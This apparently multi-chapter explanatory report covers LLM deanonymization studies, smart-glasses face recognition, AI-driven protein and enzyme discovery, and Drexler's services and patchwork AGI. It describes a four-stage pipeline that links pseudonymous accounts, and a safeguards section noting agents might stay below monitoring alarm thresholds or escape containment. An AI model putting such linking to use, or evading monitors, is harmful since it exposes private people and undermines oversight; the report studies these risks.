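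### Face recognition in consumer glasses

Meta has since worked on face recognition for its own glasses. In February 2026 the New York Times reported on the project, called Name Tag. An internal memo quoted in Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (2026) favoured launching in a "dynamic political environment", when likely critics would be busy with other things. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, asked regulators to block the feature. Three senators demanded details from Meta in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), though they acknowledged that face recognition could help blind people.

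In June, WIRED found much of the system already inside the glasses' companion app, which was on more than 50 million phones. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, Buchodi (2026) fed a test photo directly to the dormant code. The code turned the face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, searched an index on the phone by cosine similarity and displayed the alert "Person Recognized". Buchodi stressed that none of this was active for ordinary users.

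Meta said that nothing had shipped and that it was not building a central face database. A day after WIRED's report, it removed nearly all the code. An app that compares faces only with a collection on the owner's phone is much weaker than I-XRAY, which could search for anyone with a photo online. However, Meta would not tell WIRED whether it had already created the face profiles to fill that collection.

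By October, regulators in several countries were moving from warnings to restrictions on smart glasses (Kimery, 2026, *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*). US senators were again asking Meta about the privacy risks (Dent, 2026, *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*). California's governor, however, vetoed penalties for secretly recording people with glasses in places they would consider private (LAist, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) argues against device-specific rules and prefers existing laws against misuse, together with a general federal privacy law. I-XRAY partly supports this view. The glasses made the photography discreet, but a phone camera could have taken the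 same photograph, and a ban on glasses would leave the face search and the address databases in place.

### Linking accounts by what people write

No face is necessary if someone has written enough. Lermen and colleagues tested a system that links accounts through their text, in four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and summarizes the facts in them, such as city, job and hobbies.
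2. Search: embeddings find the most similar summaries among the candidates.
3. Reason: a model compares those few candidates in detail and chooses one, or none.
4. Calibrate: the system scores how sure it is of each match, so that the user can keep only the surest.

The researchers measured precision, the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of people it correctly identifies. An attacker can usually raise one by giving up some of the other. In the main experiment, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. All 987 people had publicly linked their accounts themselves, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

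| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix study | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search followed by reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embedding search produces good shortlists but is bad at distinguishing correct top matches from wrong ones, so the reasoning stage only doubles recall at 90% precision but multiplies it by ten at 99%. Some of this gain comes from the model used for the final check, GPT-5.2, a frontier model of December 2025. Letting it reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%.

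The older method did so badly partly because it had to compare people by a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, which suits forum chat poorly. A second experiment was fairer, with both methods starting from the same film ratings. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a large forum and some smaller ones, and tried to match each user's activity in the large forum to their activity in the smaller ones. At 99% precision, the older method identified none of the users and the new one identified 2.8%, but nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. Among those with ten or more films in common, the new method identified 48.1% at 90% precision.

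The third experiment split 5,000 Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and mixed the later parts in among 10,000 candidates. The full system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Search placed the right account among the first 15 for about 80% of users, and the later stages doubled recall at 99% precision compared with search alone. Scoring confidence with a tournament, in which a model repeatedly judges which of two matches is more plausible, helped a lot here but made the film results worse.

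Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are not trying very hard to hide, so real pseudonyms should be harder to break. The researchers tested a web-searching agent on 33 scientists whose interviews about AI Anthropic had conducted and published without names. The agent proposed names for 11 of them, and 9 seemed correct when the researchers checked by hand.

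For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the best models named the right person about 48% of the time. When the researchers tried all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). The true number may be higher, since nobody has a list of the right answers. But the high rates clearly apply to people who have put a lot about themselves online.

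Their study also separates the model's contribution from the search tool's. Without search, three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people from memory. Search improved every model they tested both with and without it. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the models identified them more than 88% of the time, so most of the difficulty is in finding the right page. Two of the five best models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, have open weights, so no company could cut off attackers' access to them.

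The obvious defences were weak. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that models had already identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Telling the models to protect privacy cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such attacks, because each stage looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. They kept their agent, code and processed data private.

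### A hundred wrong people

A face search that mistakes only one stranger in 100,000 for the person in the photo sounds very accurate. But in a collection of 10 million profiles it returns about

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

wrong people, as well as the right one. Someone who picks a name at random from that list will be right about 1% of the time. If the person in the photo isn't in the collection at all, every name is wrong, and the list looks much the same.

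A later reasoning stage can fix this if it brings in new evidence. Comparing the faces again will help little, because the system chose these hundred people because they resemble the photo. Suppose the photo also shows which city the person lives in and what they do for a living. If 1% of the wrong candidates live in that city, and a tenth of those have the same job, 0.1 wrong candidates remain on average. If the stage also keeps the right person 90% of the time, about 90% of the remaining matches are right. With the city alone, one wrong candidate would remain on average, and fewer than half of the matches would be right.

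In practice many of the people an attacker looks for have no match to find. Lermen and colleagues include this in a formula for precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches in which a true match exists. When there is a match, T is how often the system finds it and W is how often it names the wrong person. F is how often it names somebody when there is no match. If T = 50% and W = F = 1%, precision is 98% when every search has a match, but 33% when only one search in 100 does.

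Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attacker who keeps only the most confident matches could identify 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision, even if only one search in 10,000 has a match. This looks too optimistic. Their formula requires a false-match rate (the share of people without a true match who are wrongly matched) of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. If the rate were really one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. They warn that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

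Confidence scores can help attackers pick out correct identifications, but attackers have to know which scores to trust. In Wen and Li's tests, keeping only high-confidence answers raised the precision of the six strongest search-enabled setups from 18–45% to 89–97%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, answers the model labelled "very high" confidence were right 97% of the time, while those labelled "high" were right only 44% of the time.

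The harm from a wrong match depends on who acts on it. An advertiser wastes a fraction of a cent. A scammer can write to the easiest 9% of targets and ignore everyone else. Police looking for a particular suspect can't switch to an easier target, and their mistakes harm someone who had no part in the search. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft after treating one candidate from a face search's list of possible matches as an identification. The search had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shop's security video.

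### The surveillance dispute

A government can search records that two students can't get. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's CEO explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) why the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. US agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei worried that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full account of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei supported lawful intelligence work on foreign targets.

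The Pentagon had insisted on contracts that allow "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force the change by law. DW reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. The government applied the label, and Anthropic sued, according to Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) noted that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule out using bought data.

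Parnell's reply is about intentions, so it doesn't answer Amodei's point about what the law allows. Buying data also has legitimate uses. The Spokesman-Review mentions intelligence on foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, though critics object that the same purchases include information on Americans. It is also fair to question whether a private company should decide which lawful uses a government may make of its tools.

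One supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can turn to another company and open-weight models are already among the best at linking text to people. A limit on what agencies may buy, or on what they may do with a match, would apply whichever model they used. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress for biometric systems, such as face recognition.

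Many people can now link scattered records for little money, but some have far more access to data and legal power than others. Anthropic's dispute was about an agency with plenty of both. A stalker needs much less, since a name and a home address are enough to do harm.

### Can the same tools hold the powerful to account?

Some people hope these tools will instead help the public scrutinize people in power. Journalists and researchers already investigate governments with public material, which they call open-source intelligence. Few people have time to read all the speeches, votes, contracts and company filings that officials leave behind. If software did most of the reading and analysis, anyone could have a professional-quality account of what politicians and companies do, and self-serving decisions would be harder to hide. The Scry query about who changed sides during the FTX crisis is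 a small example.

Such systems would make mistakes, as Scry has, and a false accusation against an official can spread before anyone checks it. Access to data is a bigger obstacle, because governments can buy data about their citizens, while citizens usually depend on leaks for data about officials. In 2018 the investigative group Bellingcat and its Russian partner, The Insider, identified two Russian military intelligence officers whom Britain suspected of the Salisbury poisoning. They relied partly on leaked passport and address records, which automated reading of public websites would not have found.

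## Can composed systems make scientific discoveries, and where does laboratory work limit them?

A proof checker takes seconds, but checking a result in biology or chemistry usually requires an experiment, which can take weeks. Composed systems have still produced real results in these fields, including proteins that bind to a virus, possible new uses for old drugs and an unexplained pattern in viral DNA. These results are all preliminary, and people did nearly all of the laboratory work.

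### The Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab is a group of language-model agents that plans a research project in meetings. *Nature* published its first results in July 2025, as Stanford University (2025) announced. James Zou's group at Stanford and John Pak's at the research institute Biohub used it to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The virus had changed enough to escape many older antibodies. The design process, which *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* summarizes, went roughly like this:

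1. A "principal investigator" agent sets the agenda for a team that includes an immunologist, a machine-learning expert and a critic who looks for mistakes. All of them are language models with different instructions.
2. The team decides to start from four known nanobodies and change them slightly, and its agents write the code that links the design tools.
3. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, evaluates possible mutations.
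4. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how each altered nanobody would fit against the viral protein, and Rosetta, an older modelling program, refines the prediction.
5. A weighted score ranks the candidates, and the best 92 go to the laboratory.

The agents needed only a few days, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*. People chose the problem, gave high-level feedback, and made and tested the proteins in Pak's laboratory. Two of the 92 designs gained the ability to bind newer variants, one to both JN.1 and KP.3 and the other only to JN.1. The second design's four listed mutations include two at the same position, so a later round of the search evidently replaced an earlier choice.

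Two successes show that the system can produce something useful, but they are little evidence of what the meetings added. ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta contain most of the relevant knowledge of proteins, and a biologist with some programming skill could have connected them. To measure the agents' contribution, someone would have to test a second batch that people had designed with the same tools. The tools are also ordinary only in the sense that researchers can easily get them, since building them took years of specialist work.

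### Better designs a year later

By August 2026, a general model could run such tools far more productively. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an attempt to design proteins for 15 targets. The proteins were minibinders, which are small proteins that bind to a chosen target. Claude ran publicly available design programs inside Claude Science, a research workbench. According to Quartz, the workbench has a main agent that can hand work to other agents, a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations, and connections to more than 60 scientific databases.

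Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. The table compares the results with those of the Virtual Lab and of SAGA, a system from *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) whose agents also revise the scoring rule they use to judge designs.

| System | What it designed | Designs tested | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
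| Virtual Lab | Altered versions of known nanobodies | 92 | 2 gained binding to newer variants |
| SAGA | New nanobodies | 24 | 3 bound to the target |
| Claude | New minibinders for 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 bound, covering 14 targets |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and binding varies in strength. Chemists measure binding strength by the dissociation constant, which is lower when two molecules bind more tightly. SAGA's best design had a constant of 300 nanomolar. Anthropic counts a binder as high-affinity only if its constant is below 10 nanomolar, and Claude reached that level on at least six targets.

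Anthropic's experiment also allows a rough comparison of the effects of the model and the setup. When each model worked on all its targets in one 48-hour session, 22.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's designs bound, compared with 26.7% for the stronger Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Changing the setup therefore raised the success rate more than changing the model did, but the new setup also used well over twice as much computing time per target, and the two sets of targets were not identical. On TNFα, an inflammation protein on which several expert groups have failed, Opus 4.8 succeeded and Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why. None of the 90 designs against another target, maltose-binding protein, clearly worked.

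Anthropic says that 10% to 15% is a typical success rate in the field, but that figure comes from other campaigns with other targets. The results for the protein RBX1 are easier to interpret because Adaptyv Bio had already run a design competition for it. Mythos Preview's success rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants, but the entrants may have had much less computing power and expertise than Anthropic.

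Once the sessions had started, people only approved network requests, kept the machines running and ordered the finished proteins. But they had already given substantial guidance in a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on protein design. Adaptyv Bio concluded that Claude is at least expert-level at running protein design tools, which are notoriously awkward to set up. It also said that AI was not about to cure all diseases. Finding a protein that binds well is only the start of developing a drug, and minibinders are not a standard kind of medicine.

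Smaller tests show how much the other components can add. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports a test of Biomni, a biology agent with a large set of tools, on only ten DNA cloning tasks. Experts rated its instructions at about 4.5 out of 5, level with those of human experts and much higher than those of Claude 4 Sonnet alone. Anthropic also describes several research agents that had to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when they could call a conventional program that retrieves the records in a fixed way.

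### New uses for old drugs

The Virtual Lab's agents designed molecules, and people handled the results. Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain that the agents first read the literature on a disease and propose mechanisms that a drug might act on. The agents then suggest a laboratory test for the most promising mechanism and search the literature again for drugs to try. A model ranks these drugs by comparing them two at a time. People run the experiment, another agent analyses the data, and the conclusions feed into the next round of hypotheses.

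The team applied Robin to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and the experiments pointed to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The drug made retinal cells in a dish absorb more material, which is far from showing that it can treat the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. That may be true of this specific drug, but researchers had already studied related drugs for macular degeneration, so the idea was fairly close to existing work.

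Google's AI co-scientist met the same objection. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini agents generate hypotheses from the literature, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of such systems, credits the co-scientist with finding new uses for existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia. One of these, the melanoma drug binimetinib, strongly inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory, but doctors had already tried it on patients with this leukaemia in a small trial. The team then asked for candidates with no earlier evidence, and one of them, KIRA6, also inhibited leukaemia cells. The main attraction of reusing an old drug is that doctors already know how safe it is, and KIRA6 lacks this advantage because it is an experimental compound, not an approved medicine.

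The co-scientist also proposed a mechanism by which certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria, matching an unpublished discovery by a team at Imperial College London. *New Scientist* later pointed out that the system had received an earlier paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer. The case therefore resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, which was a new combination of public findings. Making such a combination still saves time, and the Imperial scientists found the result impressive, but the survey's phrase "independently discovered" overstates it.

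### The enzyme search by 949 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding that came from raw DNA rather than published papers. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5 one broad task, to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.

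Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search lasted 21.5 hours and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

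In one report, an agent looked at the DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could spot repetition there "by eye". After working out how many copies there were, the agent checked whether any known system or published paper matched what it had found. The DNA belongs to viruses that infect bacteria. It has a gene for the enzyme, a partner gene, and 3 to 21 copies of a repeat about 200 letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but lacks the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR. Anthropic named the new system ART.

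Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional searches find only the features that people specify. The agents' real contribution seems to be noticing a feature nobody had told them to look for. Ordinary software can easily detect repeated DNA, but somebody has to think of running it in the right place. The ability to notice the pattern came from the model, and Yoon and colleagues traced it to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. A run with a weaker model in the same scaffold would help show how much the large number of agents mattered.

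Anthropic said Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compared this with the technical report, which describes two phases. No person intervened in the search, but in the second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the biologist Ilya Finkelstein noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

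Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes that the finding was new. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not yet published. They had also shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people and earlier knowledge had guided the search more than the company implied. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. Nobody has published evidence that settles the matter. If Mestre is right about the repeats, the agents were not the first to find them, though they may still have done so independently.

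ART's function was still unknown in mid-October, after Anthropic had posted the paper on a preprint server. Anthropic's laboratory scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, and in published data from one virus these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That suggests the repeats have some purpose, but the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nothing shows that ART can edit genes. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarizes a widely shared post in which one biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. That is perhaps too dismissive, since people first noticed CRISPR as an odd set of repeats too. Still, the agents found the repeats in less than a day, and the laboratory work to explain them was unfinished weeks after the announcement.

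### Why faster thinking speeds up research only so much

When one stage of a project stays slow, it limits what anyone can gain by speeding up the rest. Suppose that experiments take a share s of the total time and that all the other work becomes k times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If experiments take 60% of the time, s is 0.6. As k grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. A project that used to take 100 days would still take 60, even if reading, planning and analysis took no time.

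| Reading, planning and analysis | Experiments | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | Unchanged | 1.25 times |
| 10 times as fast | Unchanged | 1.56 times |
| Instantaneous | Unchanged | 1.67 times |
| Unchanged | 3 times as fast | 1.67 times |
| Instantaneous | 3 times as fast | 5 times |

A system that does the thinking ten times as fast already achieves most of the possible gain, so a much better one adds little unless the experiments speed up too. Protein design seems to be reaching this point. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Claude's sessions lasted one or two days, while testing the proteins still takes weeks.

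Waiting can delay results more than the experiment itself does. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files from a routine chemical sample and asked it to work out the compound's purity and the number of hydrogen atoms behind each peak. Claude finished in under 25 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for a spectrum of this kind, so most of the delay was waiting. An agent that is always available can remove that kind of delay, even if it is no faster than a chemist at the task.

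The formula assumes that the project needs the same experiments as before, but a good system may make some of them unnecessary. If better predictions cut four rounds of testing to two, the experiments in the 100-day project would take 30 days instead of 60, and the limit would rise from 1.67 to 3.33. A higher success rate within one round mainly saves money rather than time, because a laboratory can often test 30 designs side by side about as quickly as 15. Agents can also plan many projects at once, so a field may produce more results each year even though each project takes nearly as long as before.

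Clinical trials are slower still. They can last years because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients, and more computation does not shorten that wait.

### What automated laboratories could change

Robots can speed up the laboratory work itself. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Coscientist, which combined GPT-4 with web search, a code runner and laboratory equipment. It planned and carried out some chemical reactions. The reactions were already well known, but the experiment showed that a language model's text could control laboratory instruments in much the same way as it controls a search engine.

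Later systems have combined design and testing in a repeated cycle. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, Singh, Lane and colleagues connected language models and other machine learning to an automated biology laboratory. Models propose changes to an enzyme, robots make and test the variants, and the measurements guide the next round. In four rounds over four weeks, the platform produced a version of the enzyme phytase that was 26 times as active at neutral pH, using fewer than 500 variants. The user has to supply a starting sequence and a property that the machines can measure. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have the same requirement in mathematics, but here each score requires a physical test. The platform would not help with ART, because nobody yet knows what to measure.

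Most laboratories are far from this. Zhang, Yang and colleagues write in *An AI-Native Biofoundry for Autonomous Enzyme Engineering* that existing automated laboratories often depend on rigid, device-specific scripts that work badly when an experiment changes. A model that can write and repair such scripts might reduce this problem. Robots can also work overnight and make fewer pipetting errors. But they can't make cells divide faster, so for many biological questions the gain will come from running more experiments at once.

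### Misuse and practical skill

Systems that search for helpful molecules can also search for harmful ones. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) showed in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that someone could use a drug-design model to design toxic compounds. They did not make any of the compounds. The usual reply is that a person with a harmful design still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that much of that skill comes from experience that written instructions convey poorly.

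The best evidence on whether AI can supply the missing laboratory skill comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it completed the main series, a difference that chance easily explains. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

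This result supports the reply for mid-2025 models, though so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Models have improved much since then, and a new trial might find a larger effect. Companies also use safeguards of their own rather than rely only on the difficulty of laboratory work. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic was still blocking protein design for general users of its model Claude Fable 5.

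Automation also weakens the reply by reducing the skill the user needs. Two companies that make and test proteins to order produced the ones Claude designed. As more laboratories offer such services, safety will depend more on whether they check what customers order.

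## Could a collection of narrower AI systems amount to general intelligence?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early ideas about nanotechnology, thinks that very advanced AI could take the form of a huge collection of services that each do one kind of task. Companies that make proteins to order offer a similar kind of service. A client sends in a sequence and gets back a measurement, without needing to know how the laboratory works. Together, the AI services could amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any task people routinely do, even though no single system would have that ability.

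### Drexler's services

Writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) have usually pictured it as a mind that pursues its own goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts instead from the tasks AI systems perform for people and the research and development that produces those systems. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, gives the example of a future Google Translate that can only translate, but handles puns in hundreds of languages better than any human translator.

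Any list of services has gaps, so the most important service is the one that creates new services. Suppose that a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres and none exists. With the kinds of service that Drexler lists, the work might go like this:

1. One service interprets the request and asks about whatever the hospital left out, such as which surgeons can share a theatre.
2. Another suggests several ways to build a scheduler.
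3. Development services build the candidates, and testing services try them on last year's operations.
4. The hospital picks one and starts using it.
5. Monitoring services look for bad schedules and collect complaints, and the development services use these to produce a better version.

Drexler treats learning a task and performing it as separate jobs, although a human brain does both. A scheduling system, for example, never learns to do anything else. In his view, the collection as a whole has general intelligence because it can add a service for any task it can't yet do.

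AI research also consists of tasks, so services can take over more and more of it, and better services can speed up the development of the next ones. The technology can therefore improve itself without any program having to rewrite itself. *how and why to read drexler on ai* notes that Drexler's later writing treats this kind of improvement as much harder to avoid than self-improvement by a single system.

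Drexler also argues that a system of several rational agents need not behave like one agent with one goal. A well-known voting puzzle shows how. Suppose three services choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote, and rank them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An agent with a consistent goal could score each plan and pick the highest, but no set of scores can produce these majority preferences. The example shows only that a collection can lack a consistent goal, and such a collection could still choose a harmful plan.

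Drexler accepts that people could build a powerful agent that modifies itself, but he thinks services would already offer the same abilities by then, so people would have less reason to want one. According to Alexander, Drexler still expects someone to build such an agent, and hopes the services will by then be good enough to detect and contain it.

This claim is weaker than version 3, which holds that assembly alone could reach general or catastrophic capability, because in Drexler's account the collection keeps developing new models.

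### One model that provides many services

Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after his report, and he has since acknowledged that one language model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions.

The cost of training explains much of this. Suppose that training a model from scratch for one kind of office work costs $100 million. Training separate models for fifty kinds of work would then cost $5 billion. Now suppose that a general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each kind of work. Covering all fifty would cost $1.05 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer with many tasks to automate would train one large model first.

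In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler fits language models into the theory by pointing to systems in which one model directs several specialized agents. He describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialized fields. On this view, "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role", because a model can know the core and delegate the rest.

That is a fair description of how many systems divide their work, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a model that can do almost anything counts as one more specialist, almost no discovery about models could count against the theory. Readers had already run into this problem in a forum exchange headed *EY seems to have interpreted AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence*. One participant took the services model to predict that general services would pay poorly compared with specialized ones. Another replied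 that this depended on what "general" meant. A broadly knowledgeable AI that only performs surgery would probably lose to a system built for surgery, but broad knowledge could still be useful elsewhere.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with predicting, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a group of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable, independent agent. The prediction described AI products well but their underlying systems less well, since many of the services run on the same few models.

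### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. They call this patchwork AGI.

An agent that lacks a skill or a tool passes the task to an agent that has it. If no agent can do the whole task, they split it up. This requires common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think that these standards may matter as much as the skills of the individual agents. The paper's example is a financial report:

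1. Agent A, which coordinates the work, asks agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can therefore do financial analysis that no member can do alone, partly because the example gives each agent only one tool. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code runner could attempt the whole report. In the experiments that gave teams and single agents the same tools, a coordinated team did much better at financial analysis, but teams did no better on average across all the tasks.

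The economic argument is that a frontier model costs more than most tasks are worth. Businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialized agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. The network grows faster when agents are easier to install and connect. When companies adopted electricity and computers, productivity at first appeared to fall while they reorganized, and the gains came later. If common standards make installing and connecting agents almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

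This explains why cheap specialists should multiply, but it doesn't show that together they would cover everything a person can do. A company that sends easy work to cheap agents still sends the hardest work to the best model it can afford, so adding cheap agents may lower its costs without enabling its system to do harder work.

Tomašev and colleagues support their hypothesis with reasoning and with comparisons to companies and markets, in which people achieve things that none of them could achieve alone. They ran no experiments. To show that individual agents fall short, they cite measurements in which most models could handle only software tasks that take people less than three hours. Those measurements are out of date, because as of December 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The hypothesis requires a network of agents to become generally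 intelligent before any single agent does, so rapid progress in single agents makes it less likely to be true.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose a sign that patchwork AGI has arrived, which is that a network routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough different kinds of thinking. Systems that can do more than any of their parts are already common, such as a model with a code runner. Breadth is therefore the real test, but they set no threshold for it. If a network hired people for narrow jobs or physical work but set the objectives and coordinated the work itself, they would still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

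The change could come gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better way of assigning tasks to existing agents. The sudden case, which nobody has demonstrated, is a pure example of version 3 because no model improves.

### Safeguards in a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade services inside a controlled market, an idea Tomašev and others had developed in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They propose four layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses, and they openly acknowledge the difficulties.

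| Layer | Examples | A difficulty that Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled connections to the outside, verified identities, automatic halts | Every useful connection is also a possible way out |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to attacks, a reliable way to stop it | Fully containing an agent may be impossible |
| Monitoring | Human overseers, searches for tightly linked groups of agents | Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed alarm level |
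| Outside regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Whoever captures the central controls could disable them |

Under the proposed market rules, an agent would have to deposit money before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. If agents suddenly began trading much faster or creating tools at an unusual rate, the market would raise their costs, slow them down or stop them until someone had investigated.

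A tax could deal with harm that agents do to each other. For example, if many agents share a database that they search by embeddings, an agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes the other agents' searches slower and less accurate. The market could charge for each new entry according to its similarity to existing entries, so that text that is 95% redundant would cost a lot to add and new, verifiable information would cost very little. Tomašev and colleagues note that repetition is sometimes useful, in which case the fee would discourage useful entries.

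The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four misses 10% of dangerous events. If the misses are independent, only one dangerous event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a shared weakness makes all four miss the same 2% of events, at least one in 50 gets through. The layers could easily share a weakness if the agents, the AI judges and the monitoring software all run on the same model, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

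Safer agents may also cost more to run, so careless ones could undercut them on price. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but this works only if buyers care about safety or are required to consider it.

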